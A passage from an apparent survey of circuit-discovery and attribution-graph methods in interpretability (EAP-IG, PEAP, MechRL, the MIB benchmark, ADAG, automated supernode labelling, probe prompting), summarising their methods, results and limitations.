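Hanna and colleagues addressed the problem of flat gradients with a method called EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients. The method blends the token vectors of the corrupted and clean prompts in several steps, runs the model on each blend and averages the gradients:

score = (z′(u) − z(u)) · average gradient at the input of v

Suppose that in the toy model b rises evenly from 0 to 2 as the blend moves from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. With five steps, b takes the values 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The gradients at these values are 3, 3, 0, 0 and 0, which average 1.2, so the estimated effect is (0 − 2) × 1.2 = −2.4. This is close to the true effect of −3, and more steps would bring it closer. The score for a is still −1, so b now correctly ranks first.

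EAP-IG can also use the KL divergence, which plain EAP can't. Plain EAP takes its gradients on the clean prompt, where the unpatched model matches itself, so the divergence is at its minimum and all the gradients are 0. EAP-IG can use the divergence because it takes gradients on the blended prompts, where they aren't all 0. Five steps were enough in practice, so EAP-IG still needs little compute.

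EAP and EAP-IG found circuits of similar quality on some tasks and very different quality on others. Hanna and colleagues tested six tasks on GPT-2 small and scored faithfulness on a scale where 1 matches the full model's performance on clean prompts and 0 matches its performance on corrupted ones. On subject-verb agreement, EAP produced completely unfaithful circuits at every size below 1,000 edges. Many of the heads it chose had no incoming edges in the circuit, and removing these disconnected parts left nothing at 100 and 200 edges. EAP had missed the edge from the input to the first MLP block, which the task depends on. When the task was to name a country from its capital, EAP-IG's circuits scored at least 0.2 higher than EAP's at all sizes.

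On the IOI task, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when they used the logit difference, while circuits based on real patching soon passed 0.8. Averaging the gradients also didn't consistently bring the estimates closer to the true effects of patching. EAP-IG's circuits were more faithful on many tasks because it better identified the few most important edges.

The same experiments showed why agreement with a known circuit is a poor test. A circuit can contain most of the right components and still fail because it lacks one essential edge. Hanna and colleagues also tested circuits on tasks other than the ones they were found for. The circuit for naming a category ("diamonds, and other" should lead to "gems") and the one for capitals and countries shared 58% of their combined nodes. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals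 circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. An overlap score is the same in both directions, so it can't capture this difference.

*Beyond Patching* (2026) uses gradients in another way. It finds the structure that the gradients of a prompt's paraphrases have in common, then ranks attention heads and MLP blocks by how much they contribute to that structure.

### Circuits that distinguish between positions

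ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG normally treat an edge as the same edge at every token. If the circuit includes a connection between two heads, it includes that connection at "Mary", at "store" and at the last word, although the heads may be doing useful work at only one of them. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, identify two errors that follow when a method adds up an edge's scores across positions:

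- **Cancellation.** An edge that scores +3 at one position and −3 at another has a total of 0, so the method discards it although it matters at both.
- **Overestimation.** An edge that scores 0.5 at each of ten positions has a total of 5, so it ranks above an edge that scores 4 at the one position where the computation happens.

To measure these errors on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, they ranked the edges with and without each error and compared the top 1%. Cancellation changed 17.1% of these top edges, and overestimation changed 17.5%. Using a different sample of prompts but adding up scores the same way changed less than 4%.

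Position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP) scores each edge separately at each position. It also scores the connections by which a head moves information between positions. For a head at position t that attends to an earlier position s, PEAP replaces the key or value at s, or the query at t, with its corrupted version. It then computes the resulting change in the head's output and multiplies it by the gradient, as EAP does. On the greater-than task, PEAP needed orders of magnitude fewer edges than EAP to reach similar faithfulness.

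Scoring each token position separately is easy when every prompt has the same number of tokens in the same roles, but real prompts vary. "The war" and "The Black Plague" play the same part in a sentence but have different lengths, so position 3 has a different role in each prompt. Haklay and colleagues solve this with a schema, a list of spans such as "subject" and "start year" that occur in the same order in every prompt. The method adds up the scores within each span, then averages these totals over the prompts.

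A language model can write the schema. Haklay and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote three schemas from different samples of prompts, merged them into one and marked the spans in each prompt. Software checked that the spans were in the right order and covered every token. Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o produced too few valid results to be usable. The language model labels the prompts, not the components, but its choices still affect which circuit the search finds.

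The first schemas did not account for the model being studied. For the greater-than task, Claude put all four digits of the start year in one span, whereas people had separated the first two digits from the last two. Haklay and colleagues then used gradients to mark the tokens that most affected the model's output, and gave Claude these marks along with the prompts. The new schema split the year as people had. Across the tasks, circuits found with the new schemas were about as faithful as those found with human ones, and slightly more faithful for the IOI task in Llama-3-8B. The human schema for that task came from research on GPT-2 small, so it may not have suited the larger model.

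### Training a model to do the search

All of these methods start from scratch for each behaviour. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) instead used reinforcement learning to train a single policy, a small network that chooses what to prune next, on twelve behaviours in GPT-2 small. These behaviours were four variants each of the IOI, greater-than and docstring tasks.

The policy does not search the whole graph. EAP-IG first selects the 3,000 highest-scoring edges. At each step, the policy can remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, remove all the remaining edges that leave one component, or stop. After each cut, one run of GPT-2 small measures faithfulness as

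f = 1 − (KL divergence of the circuit / KL divergence with every edge removed)

The reward at each step is the change in

Φ = w × (1 − k/K) − λ × max(0, target − f)

where k is the number of edges left and K is 3,000. The first term rewards smaller circuits. The second is a penalty that applies only when faithfulness falls below the target, and λ is large enough that it is rarely worth accepting.

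Khadka then froze the policy and applied it to seven new behaviours, such as choosing "he" or "she" for a name and completing simple syllogisms. The reported faithfulness scores ranged from 0.83 for one of the syllogisms to nearly 1 for the pronouns. Another 80 rounds of training on each behaviour raised most of the scores and shrank every circuit. Policies trained from scratch for 200 rounds produced circuits that were typically 1.65 times larger, which is good evidence that the original training had taught a general skill.

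Three controls checked whether the circuits were real. Removing a circuit from the model brought faithfulness to about 0, and so did replacing it with the same number of random edges. For the six new behaviours whose circuits were known from earlier research, the policy recovered most or all of the known components, including 11 of 12 for subject-verb agreement.

The third control is the most informative. A few hundred random edges are unlikely to form a working path from input to output, so a circuit can easily outperform them. The removal test has the weakness that Li and Subramani found in circuits of heads and MLP blocks, where removing another task's circuit often did as much damage as removing the task's own circuit. Comparing each circuit with the circuits for the other behaviours would have been a harder test.

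Khadka also compared the policy with ACDC and EAP-IG. The table gives the number of edges each method needed for a faithfulness of at least 0.9, using whichever metric suited EAP-IG better:

| Behaviour | ACDC | EAP-IG | MechRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 211 | 1,000 | 1,123 |
| Greater-than | 84 | 100 | 464 |
| Gendered pronoun | 67 | 100 | 390 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 | not reached with 3,000 | 290 |
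| Capital of a country | not reached | 3,000 | 650 (faithfulness 0.89) |

ACDC found the smallest circuits for nine of the ten behaviours in the full comparison, using about 3,400 to 20,000 runs of the model per behaviour. The policy needed about 2,500 runs per behaviour, but its original training took about 600,000 runs, and the extra training for each new behaviour took about 40,000. Khadka doesn't claim that the policy saves computation.

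The policy improved on the EAP-IG ranking it started from. Between 30% and 50% of the edges in its circuits scored too low to be included in a circuit of the same size chosen by EAP-IG score alone, and deleting these edges lowered faithfulness for nine of the ten behaviours. But the policy can't include an edge that EAP-IG did not rank in the top 3,000. Khadka excluded induction, the copying of a repeated pattern, because the selection needed about 16,000 edges before it contained a faithful circuit.

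### A shared benchmark

These comparisons use different tasks, sizes and definitions of faithfulness, so their results are hard to combine. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), provides a common test. Its circuit track covers the IOI task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about coloured objects, and school science questions, on models ranging from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Every prompt comes with fixed corrupted versions. A private test set uses names and objects absent from the public data, so a method can't succeed by fitting the circuit to particular words.

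The benchmark defines the faithfulness of a circuit C in a model N as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A method must supply circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. Plotting f against size gives a curve, from which Mueller and colleagues calculate two scores:

- **CPR** (integrated circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve. Higher is better, so it favours methods that find the components that help with the task.
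- **CMD** (integrated circuit-model distance) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1. Lower is better, so it favours methods that reproduce the model, including the components that make it worse at the task.

If a method's circuits scored 1.2 at every size, its CPR would be 1.2 and its CMD would be 0.2, compared with 1 and 0 for a perfect copy of the model. Earlier papers often mixed the aim of finding circuits that perform well with the aim of finding circuits that match the model. In the IOI circuit, leaving out the negative name movers can improve CPR but makes the account of the model less accurate.

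Both scores give little weight to circuits small enough to understand. Under the formula, circuits with more than half of the edges account for half of the area, while those with less than 5% account for only a twentieth.

The benchmark also includes a model that its creators trained to implement a known IOI circuit, so they can check that model's edges directly instead of relying on an earlier manual analysis.

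Attribution methods, including EAP and EAP-IG, and mask optimisation did best when the benchmark came out. Mask optimisation gives each component or edge an adjustable weight and uses gradient descent to switch off as many as possible while preserving the behaviour. Later in 2025, researchers competed on the benchmark in a shared task. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that two strategies were particularly effective: combining the results of several methods, and filtering out components whose contribution was unstable. It makes sense that averaging and filtering help, since the scores from a single method vary so much.

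### The ablation changes the answer

A benchmark can require everyone to use the same type of ablation without establishing that it is the right type. Miller and colleagues found that this choice affects both the faithfulness score and the task that the circuit has to perform.

The type of ablation also affects which circuit a search finds in the first place. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC with corrupted values and again with zeros. They included two tiny transformers compiled from written programs, whose circuits are known exactly. One reverses a list, and the other calculates what share of the items so far are "x". The AUC scores for edges were:

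| Task | Corrupted values | Zeros |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| Greater-than | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Docstring | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Share of "x" (compiled) | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| List reversal (compiled) | 0.20 | 1.00 |

When ACDC replaced activations with zeros, it was little better than guessing on the IOI task but perfect on the compiled programs. When it used activations from corrupted inputs instead, it did well on the language tasks but worse than guessing on list reversal, one of the compiled programs. Part of the difference on the IOI task may come from the manual circuit, because Wang and colleagues found it by replacing activations with averages over sentences much like the corrupted ones. That explanation doesn't apply to the compiled programs, so no single type of ablation was best on every task.

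Using zeros can also make a method find a circuit where there is none. Conmy and colleagues ran the searches on a network with scrambled weights, which could no longer continue repeated patterns. All the methods matched the trained network better than the scrambled one, as expected. But two older pruning methods compared with ACDC could still find subgraphs that imitated the scrambled network's output when the methods used zeros. If a method succeeds on a scrambled network, its success on the real one is weak evidence for a mechanism there. This control is easy enough to run routinely.

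Choosing a metric takes similar care when the task has no obvious right or wrong answer. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) studies anchoring, the pull that a number mentioned earlier has on a later estimate. The paper first defines a score for this pull and checks that it follows the model's behaviour, then uses attribution to look for the circuit.

### Several circuits can pass the same test

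More than one circuit may pass a test, even when the ablation and the metric are fixed. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained multilayer perceptrons to compute Boolean functions, such as "x and y". The networks were small enough that they could list and test every candidate circuit, which is impossible for a language model. In every case they found multiple explanations that met the usual criteria. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they started from an algorithm and searched the network for it, several algorithms fitted, and one algorithm could fit different parts of the network.

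This can happen whenever a network has two separate routes to the answer and either is enough. A circuit with only the first route is as faithful as a circuit with only the second, and if they are also the same size, neither faithfulness nor size gives a reason to prefer one.

Méloux and colleagues studied networks much simpler than a transformer, so their result doesn't show how many circuits a behaviour in a language model has. But the table comparing ACDC, EAP-IG and MechRL suggests that the problem isn't limited to toy networks. For the IOI task, circuits of 211, 1,000 and 1,123 edges all passed the same threshold of 0.9. The larger circuits may contain the smallest one plus many unnecessary edges, or they may include other routes to the answer, and a faithfulness score doesn't show which.

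Completeness is a stricter test, and both one-route circuits would fail it because each lacks a route that the full network has. Hanna and colleagues expect a circuit that is both faithful and complete to be close to unique. They did not test their circuits for completeness, because removing many sets of components takes a lot of computation and it isn't clear which sets to choose.

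## How do labels turn an attribution graph into a readable account?

Methods such as ACDC and EAP-IG return a list of components and edges, usually averaged over many prompts, and someone still has to work out what each component does. An attribution graph has smaller parts that are easier to label, and it normally describes a single prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the features or neurons that were active, and the most likely next tokens. Each edge's weight estimates how much one node contributed to another.

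Building a graph takes four steps:

1. Choose the parts. Researchers either replace the MLP blocks with transcoder features or keep the model's own neurons.
2. Make the model linear around the prompt, by holding parts of its nonlinear operations at the values they had in the original run.
3. Start from the output and use gradients to trace contributions back to the input.
4. Prune the nodes and edges that contributed little.

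Much of this research uses the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4, and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the logit of "Austin". The feature's attribution is then 4 × 0.5 = 2. If a "Dallas" feature supplies 3 of the 4 units, the edge from "Dallas" to "Texas" accounts for 3/4 × 2 = 1.5 of the logit.

Real graphs are too large to read node by node. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) report 600 to 5,000 features for a short factual prompt in Gemma 2 2B. Researchers therefore merge nodes with similar roles into supernodes and give each a label, such as "Texas" or "say a capital". Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) report in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that this takes a person one to two hours per graph.

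### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built circuits from the features of sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream in every layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. An autoencoder only approximates an activation vector, so they wrote each vector as

vector = sum of (feature activation × feature direction) + constant + error

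and made the error a node in the graph, next to the features. The nodes then add up to the real model, but the error nodes have no label. They accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations.

The method scores every node by its estimated effect on the output, using gradients averaged over ten steps between two prompts, and keeps the nodes that score above a threshold. On four kinds of subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance. When Marks and colleagues used neurons instead, they needed about 1,500 to explain half of it. Paid raters also found the features easier to interpret than the neurons. But removing the residual stream's error nodes, which have no labels, from the circuits severely disrupted the model.

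One circuit handles sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete", not "managers". Marks and colleagues described two pathways. In one, features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. In the other, features that detect the start of the clause help carry this information to its end. To keep the labelling manageable, they raised the threshold until only 86 nodes were left. The resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.21, which means the readable version explains about a fifth of the behaviour.

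Labels had a practical use in an experiment called SHIFT, which edited a classifier that tells professors from nurses. In the training data, gender predicted profession perfectly, so the classifier could succeed by learning either one. A person looked through the features in the classifier's circuit, judged which had nothing to do with profession, and ablated them. The edit needed no extra training examples to separate gender from profession. Marks and colleagues then tested the classifier on balanced data:

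| Classifier | Accuracy for profession | Accuracy for gender | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Best-case reference | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The groups are male and female professors and male and female nurses. An accuracy of 50% for gender means that the classifier's answers carry no information about it. SHIFT is good evidence that the person understood the features well enough to act on them, since removing misread features would not have had this effect. Gender is an easy case, though, because the person can recognise it at once.

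Marks and colleagues also ran their method on thousands of behaviours that a clustering technique from earlier research had found automatically. The method found a circuit for each behaviour, which is too many circuits for people to label by hand.

### Anthropic's circuit tracing

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method that made attribution graphs widely known. It uses cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of all the layers that follow. The features replace the MLP blocks, and the attention heads keep their attention weights from the original run. In the resulting replacement model, the path from one feature to another is linear.

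The researchers applied the method to one of Anthropic's Claude Haiku models, among others. For the Dallas question, they found features for Texas between those for Dallas and those for Austin, so the model seemed to retrieve the state before naming its capital. The graphs also gave evidence that a model selects rhymes in advance when it writes poetry. For addition, the graphs showed one pathway that adds single digits exactly and another that estimates the size of the result.

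Part of the computation stays unexplained because the transcoder's output never matches the MLP's output exactly. Error nodes make up the difference, as they do in sparse feature circuits. A graph can trace influence to an error node, but nobody can label it or see what produced it.

People lose more information when they simplify the graph. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts attribution graphs, has a human-labelled version of the Dallas graph for Gemma 2 2B, with 21 features in five supernodes. Birardi and Paulo report that about 70% of the incoming influence on its nodes, weighted by importance, comes from features that the annotator grouped, but that only 30% of the influence from the input tokens to the output flows through those features. The other 70% runs through error nodes or features that the annotator left out.

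The graph also leaves out why a head attended where it did, because the attention weights are held fixed. It shows only what information the head moved. A graph of the IOI circuit would therefore omit how the S-inhibition heads change where the name movers attend.

### Tracing neurons directly

Raw neurons need no transcoder and leave no error nodes. Arora and colleagues traced them in Llama 3.1 8B with an attribution method called RelP. To make the model linear, RelP treats part of each nonlinear operation as a constant when it calculates gradients:

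| Operation | What it does | What RelP holds constant |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | divides the stream by its overall size | the divisor |
| SiLU, the nonlinearity in the MLP | multiplies x by σ(x), a number between 0 and 1 | σ(x) |
| Attention | averages values from earlier positions | the attention weights |

Suppose x is 2. Then σ(x) is about 0.88 and the SiLU's output is 1.76. The true gradient is 1.09, so multiplying the input by the gradient gives 2.18, more than the output it is supposed to account for. If σ(x) is treated as a constant, the gradient is 0.88 and the product equals the output, 1.76.

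Llama's MLPs also multiply pairs of numbers, and unmodified gradients would count each product twice. If the numbers are 3 and 4, each would get credit for the whole product of 12, for a total of 24. RelP halves the gradient, so each gets 6. With these rules, the contributions at every layer add up to the logit. The rules don't change the forward pass, and Arora and colleagues tested their circuits on the original model.

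RelP found more faithful circuits of neurons than averaged gradients did in Arora and colleagues' experiments, and it needs one backward pass instead of ten. This is one reason they needed only about 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement, while Marks and colleagues needed about 1,500 to explain half of the performance. The other reason is that Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations before the MLP mixes their contributions together. Earlier comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP's output vector, after this mixing, and measuring before it made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The two experiments also used different models, so the two neuron counts are not directly comparable.

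Small sets of neurons can still have many connections. With edges included, the circuits needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%.

For the Dallas question, tracing found 257 neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Arora and colleagues read Choi and colleagues' labels for these neurons, picked out 23 with especially meaningful labels and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups match the ones Anthropic found with a different model and different units. Arora and colleagues tested the groups by multiplying each one's activations by a number between −4 and 4, chosen separately for each group. Every group except "state" changed the model's top answer, and suppressing "Texas" made the model name the capital of another state.

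One "say a capital" neuron had the label "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". The label describes the word on which the neuron is active, but the neuron's effect is to make the model answer with a capital. Changing this neuron's activation alone switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

The six groups contain 9% of the traced neurons, and a person chose those neurons because their labels made sense. This exercise doesn't show what the other 234 contribute.

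### ADAG: grouping neurons by causes and effects

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the work that people had done by hand on the Texas circuit. The system traces a graph, describes what each neuron does in it, groups the neurons and labels the groups.

It begins with the same RelP tracing. The target is the sum of the five highest logits, and a neuron with activation m gets the attribution

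attribution = m · ∂(target)/∂m

ADAG keeps the neuron if its attribution is more than 0.5% of the target. It then calculates two attribution profiles for each neuron:

input profile at token i = x(i) · ∂m/∂x(i)

output profile for answer j = m · ∂logit(j)/∂m

Here x(i) is the vector of the input token. The input profile shows which words in the prompt activated the neuron, and the output profile shows which answers the neuron made more or less likely.

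Ordinary labels rely on the text around the token where a neuron is active. Arora and colleagues tested whether that text is enough by sampling 128 neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and measuring how much of each neuron's activation came from the eight tokens before it. Those eight tokens explained the activation well only in the first three layers. A neuron's effect on the output can also be distant. More than half the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a predicted token was at an earlier position. A label written from a short excerpt can therefore miss both the cause of a neuron's activity and its effect.

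The next step compares the neurons. For each prompt, ADAG calculates the cosine similarity between two neurons' input profiles, A, and between their output profiles, C. It sets negative values to 0 and combines the two with the harmonic mean:

similarity = 2AC / (A + C)

Suppose two neurons both respond to "Dallas", so A is 0.9. If they also promote similar answers, with C at 0.6, their similarity is 0.72. If one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it, C is negative and their similarity is 0, so they are unlikely to end up in the same group. An ordinary average of 0.9 and 0 would be 0.45, which could put them in the same group. Their effects would then partly cancel when someone ablated the group.

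ADAG averages these similarities over all the prompts in which both neurons appear, and then applies spectral clustering. This treats the neurons as points in a network, linked more strongly the more similar they are, and looks for groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. If S is the table of similarities and D is a diagonal matrix with each neuron's total similarity, the method computes

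L = I − D^(−1/2) S D^(−1/2)

The eigenvectors of L with the k smallest eigenvalues give each neuron k coordinates. The k-means clustering algorithm then sorts the neurons into k groups by these coordinates.

As intended, the harmonic mean almost eliminated pairs with completely opposed effects within a group. With 64 groups, their share rounded to 0.0%, compared with 10.3% for k-means applied directly to the profiles. But the groups are not sharply separated. The silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly distinct groups and about 0 for overlapping ones, was 0.19 with 64 groups and 0.07 with 16. A person also has to choose k, the number of groups, which partly determines how many distinct steps the model appears to have. Arora and colleagues used 64 for questions about state capitals and 256 for addition.

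### How good are ADAG's labels?

ADAG generates two labels for each group, one for the average input profile and one for the average output profile, and scores them with a simulator in the usual way. For inputs, the explainer and simulator are the small Llama models that Choi and colleagues trained. For outputs, Claude Haiku 4.5 is both explainer and simulator. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then condenses the two labels into a short name.

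To compare these labels with a person's, Arora and colleagues gave the same information to an expert. The expert and the language models labelled eight groups that people had already put together for the Texas circuit. The average correlations were:

| Label | Human expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| Outputs | 0.648 | 0.812 |

The language models' labels scored as well as the expert's on inputs and clearly better on outputs. However, the comparison used one expert and eight groups, and each language-model score is the best of 20 attempts. In a separate test, going from 5 attempts to 20 substantially raised input-label scores. Claude Haiku also wrote the output labels it later used to make predictions, which may favour its own way of describing things. Scores for individual groups varied widely. For the "say Austin" group, the expert's input label scored 0.665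 and the language model's scored 0.437.

Arora and colleagues then ran the whole system on the questions about capitals. In its undamaged state, the model answered the Dallas question with "Austin" 96.5% of the time. They tested the groups by setting the activations in one group at a time to zero:

| Group removed | Most likely answers |
|---|---|
| "capital city first token" | Texas 93.4%, Oklahoma 3.2% |
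| "Dallas Texas" | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1%, Atlanta 11.8% |
| "not[southern capitals]" | Austin 98.4%, Texas 1.2% |

Removing each group has an effect that fits its label. Without the group that starts the name of a capital, the model names the state. Without the "Dallas Texas" group, it is much less confident about which state the question refers to. The third group suppresses southern capitals, so removing it makes "Austin" slightly more likely.

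The groups in the table are exceptions. Of the 25 groups tested on this question, 22 left "Austin" at 94% or higher. Some of those 22 may do very little, and others may have backups.

Labels can also point to the cause of a mistake. On a question whose answer was Atlanta, the model tended to say "Georgia". Removing the group labeled "state name bias" made "Atlanta" the top answer, with 43.6% against 34.0% for "Georgia". None of the other 19 groups tested had this effect.

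But the labels are unreliable in detail. Arora and colleagues list the groups twice, and the names don't always match. One group is called "Los Angeles California" in one list and "state tokens" in the other. The input label for "Dallas Texas" gives "hard drinks" as an example of a location. In a larger model, Qwen3 32B, removing a group called "Sacramento S-capitals" cut "Austin" from nearly 100% to 1.0%. The name suggests a group unrelated to Austin, but Arora and colleagues describe it as a broad group for capitals.

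In a case of harmful medical advice, ADAG also identified groups of neurons. Changing their activations made such advice much more or less frequent.

### Grouping features by their labels

Patel and colleagues asked how far a much simpler method would go. They used transcoder features in Gemma 2 2B and a single language model, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, for all the labelling and grouping. GPT-5 mini first labels each feature from five texts on which it is active and from the tokens it promotes or suppresses most. It then sorts the labels into supernodes in three passes:

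1. Propose supernodes for the 50 most influential features.
2. Assign the remaining features in batches of 50, or leave them ungrouped.
3. Clean up, by merging groups that mean the same thing, dropping irrelevant ones and moving misplaced features.

The instructions separate features that represent a thing from features that make the model say it, so "Texas" and "say Texas" are different groups. The method uses no gradients or clustering beyond those used to build the graph. It costs about $0.05 for a graph of 40 to 80 features and about $0.60 for one with about 585.

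To test the method, Patel and colleagues wrote 100 questions with an unstated middle step, such as the state that contains Dallas or the country that contains Munich. The method found a supernode for the middle step in 97 of them. Suppressing these supernodes lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling their activations raised it. In two of the other three questions, the graph contained the right features but GPT-5 mini had not grouped them. In the third, the pruned graph did not contain them.

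GPT-5 mini receives the prompt and the three most likely answers along with the feature labels. It might therefore use the fact that Dallas is in Texas to propose a Texas group, whatever the features are. Its instructions are to take names from the feature labels and not from the prompt. The suppression test is better protection, because suppressing an invented group would probably not change the answer in the expected direction.

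Patel and colleagues also compared the automatic supernodes with ones people had made for 15 graphs. In one test, they gave a language model a supernode's label and ten feature labels, and asked it which feature belonged to the supernode. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. The automatic supernodes scored 93.4% and the human ones 66.6%. When they limited the method to the 50 or 100 most influential features, which made its groups closer in size to the human ones, it scored 81% to 83%. This test favors the automatic method, because GPT-5 mini had grouped features with similar labels. In a second test, they asked which texts activate the features in the group, and the automatic supernodes scored 83.2% and the human ones 81.8%.

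Labelling a graph costs $0.05, so labelling a thousand would cost about $50. At that price, researchers can search for interesting graphs instead of choosing them in advance. Patel and colleagues labelled graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia sentences, had GPT-5.4 rate them on criteria such as hidden steps and unexpected mechanisms, and read the ten highest-rated graphs themselves. They found two of the ten interesting.

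One of the two graphs was for the sentence "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which the model continued with "Fork". Several supernodes were about rivers, although the sentence doesn't mention water. The model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River", so it may have been planning to name a river. Alternatively, it may have learned that "North Fork" usually belongs to a river, which would activate the same features without any plan. The other graph was for a sentence about a film that won "the Academy Award for Best", and it had a separate supernode for each award category among the model's candidate continuations. Patel and colleagues treat graphs as a source of hypotheses, and the hypotheses from these two still need to be tested with further experiments.

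### Where labels are too coarse

The method failed on arithmetic. Patel and colleagues ran it on about 200 addition problems, and the supernodes revealed neither of the pathways that Anthropic had described. Only 12 of the 1,885 supernodes had names that described an arithmetic mechanism. Most were named after symbols in the problem, such as "plus sign", and many of the rest were variations on "say a number". A language model could still match a feature to its supernode 87% of the time. Scores of this kind measure whether the members of a group belong together, so they can be high even when the groups explain nothing.

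ADAG did better at describing addition, probably because it groups neurons by what they do over many prompts. Arora and colleagues traced all 10,000 sums of two two-digit numbers in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. One group, labeled "sums near 42", was active mainly when the total was around 40 or 140. Another, "correct even operand sums", was active when the total was even. These are plausible steps in a calculation, and labels for the symbols "1" or "+" would not reveal them. But when they set each group to zero or doubled it for the sum 18 + 24, no single group changed the top answer. Their description is more informative than Patel and colleagues', but they haven't yet shown that any one of these groups is necessary.

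Patel and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They used only one model to write the labels and studied only one model. GPT-5 mini doesn't receive a feature's layer, the token it is active on or the strength of its connections to other features, all of which people use when they read a graph. Features that act at different stages of the computation can therefore be grouped under the same label.

Results also depend on whether the graph is built from neurons or transcoder features. When Patel and colleagues applied the method to raw neurons, it placed only 21.6% of them in a supernode, compared with 60.2% of transcoder features. For a question about Burlington, it found a "Vermont" supernode among the features but not among the neurons.

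### Probe prompting

Birardi and Paulo group features by how they respond to a few new prompts, called probes. A language model reads the original prompt, picks out its main concepts and writes four or five similarly structured probes about them. For the Dallas question, one probe is "The capital city of Texas is Austin". Software then measures where each feature is most active in each probe.

Probes help when a single prompt is ambiguous. One feature was labeled "Say (capital)" because "capital" follows the words it was active on. In the Dallas question, it was active on "is", which might suggest a label about the verb. In the probes, it was also active on "the" and "as", and its strongest activation was on "the" just before "capital".

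Fixed rules assign each feature one of four roles:

| Role | Pattern across the probes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | most active on the same word in at least 80% of probes | "Texas" whenever Texas appears |
| Concept | most active on several related words | words for places |
| Relationship | spread over much of the prompt | "(containing) related" |
| Say X | most active on words such as "is" or "the" before a particular word | "Say (Austin)" |

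Features with the same role and name form a supernode. Because no language model decides the grouping, a researcher can see which threshold put a feature in its group and change that threshold. The thresholds came from trial and error on a few circuits, and Birardi and Paulo did not measure how sensitive the results are to them.

For the Dallas question, the rules placed 458 of 1,182 features in eight supernodes. These supernodes carried 53% of the influence from the input to the output, compared with 30% for the human version of the graph, but they contained more than 20 times as many features.

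### From a readable group to a causal test

Birardi and Paulo tested whether supernodes do what their names suggest by trying to replace one specific answer with another. Ablation is only a weak test of this, and label scores don't measure it.

Suppose that the prompt is about a city in Indiana and the aim is to make the model answer as if it were in Minnesota. They subtract the contribution of the features labelled "Indiana" and "Indianapolis" from the residual stream, and add a multiple of the contribution that the matching Minnesota features made in their own graph. The swap succeeds if the model names St. Paul. As controls, they used the same number of random features from the same layers, and also the features with the most influence in the graph, whatever their labels. They ran the test on four kinds of two-step questions:

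| Question about | Pairs | Labelled supernodes | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The controls make this convincing. In three of the four domains, the random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled ones did, but they rarely produced the intended answer. A test that measured only suppression of the original answer would have ranked the random features higher in those domains.

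Birardi and Paulo also compared their automatic supernodes with the human-made ones for Dallas. Starting from each of the other 49 states, they tried to switch the answer to "Austin" with each set. They succeeded 40 times with the automatic supernodes and 38 times with the human-made ones, so the automatic grouping was about as useful as a person's.

The success rates reflect the best setting found for each pair. Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of input, middle-step and answer features, and varied the strength when the default failed. The controls had a similar search over strengths, so the comparison is fair, but a user who tried only one setting would succeed less often. Using all three kinds of features was the best choice for only 15% of the state pairs.

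The swap amplifies both state features and features with labels such as "Say (Austin)". Making the "Say (Austin)" features much stronger could produce "Austin" even if the model never recalled Texas, so only a swap restricted to the state features would test that middle step by itself. The swap also often uses activations several times their normal size, so success shows that the features can produce the answer, but not how much the model relies on them in an ordinary run.

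## Can an AI agent work out what each part of a circuit does?

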